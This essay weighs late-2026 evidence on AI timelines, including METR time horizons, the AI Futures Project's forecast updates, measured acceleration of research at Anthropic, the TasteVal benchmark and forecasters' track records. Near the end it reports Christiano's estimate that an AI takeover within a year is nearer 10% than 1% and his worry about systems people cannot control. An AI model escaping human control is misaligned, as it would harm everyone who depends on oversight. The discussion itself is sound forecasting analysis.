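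METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't contradict the trend, which comes mostly from tasks that a program can grade, but they are a reason not to assume that "a week of work" includes every kind of work.

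### When a rising score lengthens a timeline

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timeline in August 2025, even though AI had improved faster than usual that year. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was quite possible, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Such progress might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 was 1.8 doublings short of that, a gap that would take another eight months to close at the 2025 pace.

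Even the 135-day doubling time might have overstated the pace of progress. Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-off jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to near the historical rate. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Going from GPT-5's 25 minutes at 80% success to a month of work requires 8.6 doublings, which would take about four years at that rate. Reaching a month by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance.

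Greenblatt also expected a substantial delay between AI that could do month-long benchmark tasks and AI that could do all the research engineering at an AI company, and a further delay before AI could do all AI research. Those delays left little time for full automation by the start of 2029, so he cut that forecast by ten points.

A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap while it kept working on something stronger. This is a general problem with judging progress by public models, because a company's commercial choices can look like a change in the pace of research. Greenblatt's case was stronger than the objection suggests, because he was comparing eight months of releases with what he had thought possible in January.

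The trend since then supports short timelines much more strongly. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5, Astra's 80% horizon is about seven hours. If that horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of work in January 2028, almost exactly the date to which Greenblatt had given a one-in-four chance. He had already reversed his cut by April 2026.

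### Which horizon stands for AGI

To get an AGI date from a trend in hours, a forecaster has to decide how many hours AGI requires. Greenblatt's one-month threshold is where he thinks automation might start to speed up AI research substantially, which is well short of AGI. Others might choose a whole career, or a year because that is long enough to test most of what a job demands.

The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026. A year is 2,000 working hours.

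| Target | Doublings needed | One every 6.4 months | One every 3.6 months | First takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | October 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| One year | 5.6 | September 2029 | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| Three years | 7.2 | July 2030 | November 2028 | April 2028 |
| A 40-year career | 11.0 | July 2032 | December 2029 | September 2028 |

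If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the choice of target moves the date by more than two and a half years. Requiring 80% success would add about nine months if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as it was for GPT-5. If today's horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, each date in that column would shift by only about four months.

The last column assumes mild *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth might speed up this way because longer tasks may not keep requiring new skills. A person who can run a three-month project, keeping track of what has been tried and recovering from mistakes, probably has most of the skills a three-year project needs. An AI with all those skills might match people at every task length, so its horizon would be infinite even though its ability was limited. In the last column, AI passes every finite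 horizon by September 2029, so the choice of target matters much less.

In August 2025 Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that this effect would make doublings twice as fast, on average, before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. Two people can therefore agree on every data point METR has plotted and still have quite different timelines.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its measure

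The AI Futures Project built its first forecasting model around the time horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model calculates how much effective compute AI would need to reach that horizon. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, given the supply of chips and researchers and the help from AI itself, to predict when it will reach that amount.

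At first the model's users moved their forecasts later than 2027. In January 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. The team's new forecast for superintelligence was 2034, and Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

In April the AI Futures Project moved the other way, and Kokotajlo's median became mid-2028, partly because of a shorter doubling time and partly because he cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one. He had to judge how long a task AI must handle before a company could do without its programmers, because no Automated Coder exists to measure. With a steady doubling every four months, going from three years to one saves about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his median.

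By August the team wanted a measure with a clearer endpoint. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether a finite one does, and that disagreements about superexponential growth lead to very different predictions. The team therefore added two other measures and gave most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

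An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method gives a date of May 2028 for an Automated Coder.

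If an Automated Coder instead needs an uplift of 32, as the team's full model suggests, the date is only about four months later. The starting point matters more. Using the 4 from Anthropic's staff survey would bring the date forward to September 2027, while using 1.2, the top of METR's range, would push it back to May 2029. The team has switched from a measure whose current value is fairly well known to one whose current value is disputed, in return for a clearer target. That seems reasonable, since better studies can settle what AI contributes today, but nobody can measure a future system.

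The third measure is revenue. The team compared the leading AI company's annualised revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to check, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power the company sets aside for customers.

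Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three. He chose them before calculating the results, but according to the update, the team may still have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

Less than three months later, on 10 November, the team changed its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two later milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could use only one or the other. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the team's version of AGI, beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

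| Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely to arrive during 2027, according to every forecaster on the team |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August, Kokotajlo had the team's earliest forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

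The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which the team inferred that AI progress there was 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4%. A result that improbable should make a forecaster change the forecast a lot or doubt the model, and the team did some of both.

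To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the futures also had to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The team's simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, though one based on staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. None of these extrapolations uses the time horizon.

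The February date is less trustworthy than the others because it is based on a small and unusual fraction of the model's futures. If the model gave what happened a low probability because its structure is wrong, discarding the other futures won't fix the structure. METR also wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up at Anthropic of 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI would be contributing a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and much of the reason for the November update would disappear.

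### Whether the scale has real units

Extrapolating a trend in benchmark scores assumes that equal gains in score represent equal gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability satisfies this assumption. One more point on a benchmark could be a tiny improvement or an enormous one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

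Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. An old model answers all the easy questions, and a new one also answers half the hard ones, so the score rises from 50% to 75%. If the designer had included 150 easy questions and the same 50 hard ones, the two models would have scored 75% and 87.5%, and progress would look half as fast. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean a model is three-quarters of the way to AGI, because the score depends on the designer's mix of easy and hard questions.

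Forecasters can run into the same problem when they combine many measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with their scenario's. Grouping the predictions by category put AI progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had reasons for preferring the lower figures, but a pace of 58% would lead to quite different dates than a pace of 84%.

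This objection applies only partly to time horizons. An hour is a real unit, and adding easy tasks to METR's set doesn't automatically raise every horizon the way it raises a percentage score. The prediction that AI will soon complete week-long software tasks also means something outside the benchmark. But hours measure the length of the tasks, and each doubling in length may not reflect the same increase in ability.

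Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved only slightly could have gone from 3 minutes to 30, and a forecaster would have seen several doublings.

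This is less of a problem for forecasts that start from 40 hours, well outside the flat region. But nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a week and a year, because METR has few tasks of that length.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, although it has found similar growth rates in other fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the 80% horizons expected on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the benchmark's doubling time is too short to use for real work.

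The slope is most useful for predicting how AI will do next on tasks like METR's. The time from those tasks to AGI needs a separate estimate. In August 2025, Greenblatt's median estimate was that fully automated research engineering would come about two years after AI could do month-long benchmark tasks. At the current doubling time, AI would reach 80% success on those month-long tasks about 16 months after September 2026, so the two years that METR's trend can't predict would be the longer part of the wait.

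## Evidence from real work and AI research

Greenblatt estimates a two-year gap between AI completing month-long benchmark tasks and AI automating research engineering. Forecasters can't check that estimate with another benchmark, but they can look at work that people wanted done anyway. They can track how fast an AI company is improving its models, how well AI chooses experiments, how much paid work it takes over, and whether it can answer questions the best human experts couldn't. These measures are harder to saturate than test questions, and improving them usually gives a company more than a higher score. They are also slow and messy, and companies keep many of them secret.

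### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

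The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the analysis. Other ways of handling the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased models also made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but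 the unreleased models rule that out.

A faster pace doesn't show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, matching the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast.

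Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

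The doubled pace is informative because few people predicted it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and even Kokotajlo's model gave a result this high less than a 4% chance. Forecasters with longer timelines generally expected AI to contribute less than that, so the result counts more heavily against their forecasts. Mowshowitz updated only slightly because he had already expected something similar, and he says that anyone making a major update now had probably made a mistake earlier.

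Anthropic had also set its own threshold. Under its safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

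### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI's help with research speeds up only the improvement in algorithms. If algorithms accounted for half to two-thirds of earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

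Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same computing power, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps rising, and her rough estimate for today is 10 times as much labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

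The estimate is very sensitive to its starting figure. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is the figure METR gets when it includes every developer's models, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

This range matters because at least one forecaster had named a threshold inside it. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that staff were really getting four hours' work out of each hour. According to its title, a real gain of that size would "radically shorten" the forecaster's timelines. Cotra's estimate is well above that threshold, but the 1.4 figure is below it.

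Staff reports are consistent with Cotra's view, but they can't settle the matter. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Output figures have similar problems. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as many lines of code per day, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

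### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

If computing power for experiments limits AI research, an AI that chooses better experiments could speed it up without new chips. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research tried to measure this skill in *TasteVal* (2026), using eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer.

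Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and an AI reached it in 20, the AI's *compute multiplier* is 2.

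The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the best expert attempts, but the margin could be small. The multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, including the chip, while a human attempt cost $9,123.

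The final scores show no such acceleration. Measured by the quality of the finished result, regardless of how long it took, leading models' performance has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can be real because progress on these tasks slows towards the end. For example, an expert might reach 90% of their final score in 20 hours and spend another 20 on the rest. An AI that ends at 90% then has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1, so a small gain in quality doubles the multiplier. The three-month figure is right for estimating how much computing power AI could save, but it would badly exaggerate how quickly AI's research results are improving.

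Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI label 540 of the models' submissions for novelty, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this result alone doesn't support a long timeline. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so we can't tell from this test whether AI is worse than humans at inventing.

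The experts had one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and ignored later improvements smaller than that. A research team that mistakes luck for progress can waste a lot of computing power at a larger scale.

TasteVal supports short timelines mainly because it found that AI's skill at choosing experiments is growing faster than even Kokotajlo had assumed. In his model, this skill doubles with about every eight points gained on the Epoch index, while Jaffe and Sherburn found a doubling every 4.6 points. Putting their figure into the model moves its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the trend continues, that it holds for experiments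 on thousands of chips, and that AI gets better at choosing research problems at the same rate.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problems, which is much harder to score. Anthropic built a separate benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time.

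### Paid work and revenue

According to published Anthropic figures that Patel quotes, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from these figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Claude has also improved at work with unclear instructions. Tom's Hardware reports that in May it succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This is better evidence of how well Claude would do a job than a score on well-defined problems. But Anthropic chose the tasks and reported the results just after filing to go public, and its engineers know better than almost anyone how to get useful work out of Claude.

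Someone with a short timeline would expect the 26% to keep rising quickly, while someone with a long one would expect it to level off once AI has taken over the parts of the job that are easy to check. Six months of growth from almost nothing fits both views, so the figures for 2027 will be much more informative. Spending is a poorer guide. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage went from about $1,000 of AI coding a day to over $7,000 during the summer, but that increase is only indirect evidence of how valuable the help was.

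Revenue covers far more kinds of work, because customers pay for whatever they find useful. In May, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

Much of that acceleration could come from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up more of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. If OpenAI grows 3.5 times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.8 times in a year when Anthropic starts with a fifth of it and 6.75 times when Anthropic starts with half, even though neither company has sped up. A forecaster who treats accelerating revenue as a milestone should look at each company separately.

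By November revenue growth was slowing, and Patel asked Christiano why, if METR had found that progress had doubled. Slower growth would make sense if gains on well-defined tasks don't carry over to most jobs. But it is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which could begin before customers had any use for the newest models. Revenue growth can also slow because companies cut prices or keep their computing power for research instead of selling it.

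### What AI proved in 2026

The year's mathematics is the hardest test AI has passed, in the sense that the best human experts had tried the same problems for decades and failed. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly will always keep flowing smoothly. In 88 hours, OpenAI's agents found a proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a lot of help from AI, proved that blow-up can happen without any outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog.

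The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, says that the zeta function equals zero only on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The locations of these zeros control how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate, so hundreds of earlier theorems assumed the hypothesis, and they are now established.

To use these results as evidence about AI, we need to know who had the ideas. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Riemann proof was a collaboration between a mathematician and an AI, so it isn't a clean test of what AI can do alone. In both cases, the computer check establishes whether the proof is correct, but not how much of it the AI would have found without help.

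These results remove one reason for a long timeline. Patel acknowledges that AI's progress had been greatest where checking is easiest, as in finding counterexamples, and much slower in building theories. The Navier–Stokes result is a counterexample, since a single flow that blows up is enough. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has to cover infinitely many zeros, so it gives anyone who thought AI could only find counterexamples a reason to reconsider. But very few jobs resemble these problems, which people had all stated precisely long before AI attempted them and whose finished proofs can be checked.

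### From mathematics to AI research

Patel now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field soon after, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027. His argument requires only that AI research resemble mathematics closely enough, not that AI first become good at most jobs.

He starts with the speed of AI's progress in math, from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem three years later. If AI research follows a similar path, mediocre results today are weak evidence of what AI will do in two years.

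He then argues that AI's weaknesses matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that train better models, and don't much mind whether anyone understands why they work. They would find the equivalent of working through random conjectures enormously valuable. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen how useful one of its main components was. In mathematics, AI is best at this kind of work, connecting known ideas from neighbouring fields.

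Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define the measure of success before AI can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into measures nobody can game is "most of the game of making AGI". Patel replies that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is the basis of the first stage of training. Others are how many open mathematical problems it can solve, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that a better learning method usually improves results in many areas at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

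I think Wu's argument about measures of general ability is stronger than Patel's. By September, GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's tools, had scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, yet Patel still can't use it as a video editor, so a measure that looks general may not be. Patel's case is stronger for the prediction of unseen text, which has improved alongside nearly everything else models do.

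In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the practice scores for four of the tasks, so a model had to work out for itself what counted as progress. This roughly halved the compute multipliers of both models they tested, the older Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 5.0. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the human experts didn't work under the same handicap. But the newer model was still about nine times as efficient as the older one. Without a clear measure, AI seems to do worse but still improve, which on balance supports Patel.

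Another objection is that AI progress depends on data, which AI can't just think up. Patel paid for an experiment with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. But most of the improvement in public datasets came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers the objection for general text, but it doesn't show where AI would get data on skills that people rarely write down, such as calming an angry client.

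### Why abilities could stay uneven

Jim, a reader who uses AI every day at work, told Patel that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel largely agrees. He says AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that well-defined coding is a small part of an industry that makes up about 1% of the economy. But he also points out that GPT-6, despite its gaps, does basically everything much better than GPT-3. He thinks most of the gaps would close if AI researchers could make as much progress in a single year as was made between those two models.

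The gaps in today's models are good evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, but much weaker evidence that it won't arrive soon. Anyone defending a long timeline has to argue that AI won't speed up its own development enough to close those gaps.

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, makes that argument. In his debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he says the evidence isn't strong enough to give a high probability to a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, each improvement helps to find the next, and the process continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out. METR's study doesn't refute him, because a company can double its pace and then get stuck at the new one if good ideas become harder to find or its researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

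The economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues, whose model Jaffe and Sherburn discuss, estimated from reported productivity gains that AI was supplying only about 60% of the effect needed for software progress to sustain itself. Their estimate left out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. Adding TasteVal's trend makes progress in the model self-sustaining under most of their assumptions, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the budget still pays for human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and never when experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

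Those jobs are probably the hardest to check. METR found a doubled pace on well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far this applies to more complex work. Models also failed to design useful tests of AI for METR. Toby Ord's doubt about whether AI can ask powerful questions is also relevant, because AI research may need some such questions, although Patel has shown that it needs fewer than mathematics does.

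### How informed people read the same evidence

These forecasts all date from November 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if AI companies don't slow down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
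| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |

Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. His one-in-three figure covers only one year. If the same chance applied to each of the next two years, which he hasn't claimed, the total would be about 56%, close to Kokotajlo's view. He also thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre, without practising every human job, could be far too capable for people to compete with or control. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed.

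Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Once that happens, he expects that today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, will disappear fairly quickly. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%.

Cotra calls METR's study the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She and Erdil disagree about whether it will compound. Both could accept that progress at Anthropic has doubled and that AI is the main cause, but Cotra could see the doubling as an early point on a steepening curve, while Erdil could see it as a step up to a new level.

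### What would divide them now

An AI proof of another famous theorem would do little to settle this disagreement, since Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect AI to keep improving at problems with checkable answers. Revenue is also weak evidence, because it responds too slowly to AI progress and depends on too many other things. It would be most useful to see whether the speed-up at an AI company keeps growing when its computing power isn't growing any faster than before.

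METR could measure this by repeating its study in the summer of 2027. A reasonable threshold would be progress, caused mainly by AI, at four times the historical rate, well above the current interval's upper bound of 2.8. The forecasters would have to agree beforehand on which models to include, since that choice alone moved this year's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic would also have to let METR publish its reasons for crediting AI.

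To see how far such a result might move them, take Kokotajlo's "over 50%" as 55%. Suppose both men think AI research has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by next summer if an intelligence explosion is coming before 2029, and a 10% chance if it isn't. These two figures are invented.

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion before 2029, today | 55% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching the threshold | 32% | 18% |
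| Chance of an explosion if progress reaches it | 86% | 56% |
| Chance of an explosion if it falls short | 40% | 12% |

Either result would bring their views somewhat closer together, because they disagree about how likely each result is. A fourfold speed-up would make Erdil think an explosion more likely than not. If the speed-up were smaller, Kokotajlo would lower his probability of an explosion to below 50%, although he could fairly say that half of the futures he worries about would also show a smaller speed-up at that point.

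A forecaster who defines AGI by what it can do in every occupation needs another milestone. Research at Anthropic could speed up fourfold while AI still couldn't edit Patel's videos. A good companion measure would be how often customers accept AI's work on ordinary paid jobs with vague instructions. If AI research sped up and the acceptance rate hardly moved for a year, that would be the best evidence yet that AI's abilities stay uneven.

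## What forecasters' records show

Until late 2027, nobody can score the forecasts that Christiano, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Patel made in November. But many older forecasts can already be scored, and most of those about AI's abilities predicted slower progress than occurred. A forecaster who has made this error several times in a row has to decide whether to move their AGI date earlier than the latest results alone would justify.

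### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later happened. QuALITY, in the last row, is a test of reading long passages.

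| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The experts put the chance of a gold medal at 8.6%, close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky, so his intuition about theorem proving was probably typical of people who followed AI.

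All four results favour the experts, but all four also reflect unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply, and an onlooker who had trusted the groups equally should now trust the experts' view of AI about 65 times as much as the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single surprise, the right ratio is between 2 and 4. Even that smaller ratio is slight evidence for earlier AGI dates, because the experts also had shorter timelines. They gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

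The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, and anyone correcting AI forecasts shouldn't assume that they did.

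Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule either. Combining forecasts cancels only the mistakes that people make separately, so it can't remove one that nearly all of them share, such as expecting too little of language models.

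The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest ran the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed. It covered five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
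| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The high one, 88% on SWE-bench Verified, was probably unattainable because faulty problems limit an honest score to roughly 84%. The FrontierMath forecast matched a score calculated with an answer key that Epoch AI later corrected, so the forecasters may have predicted the score and still underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

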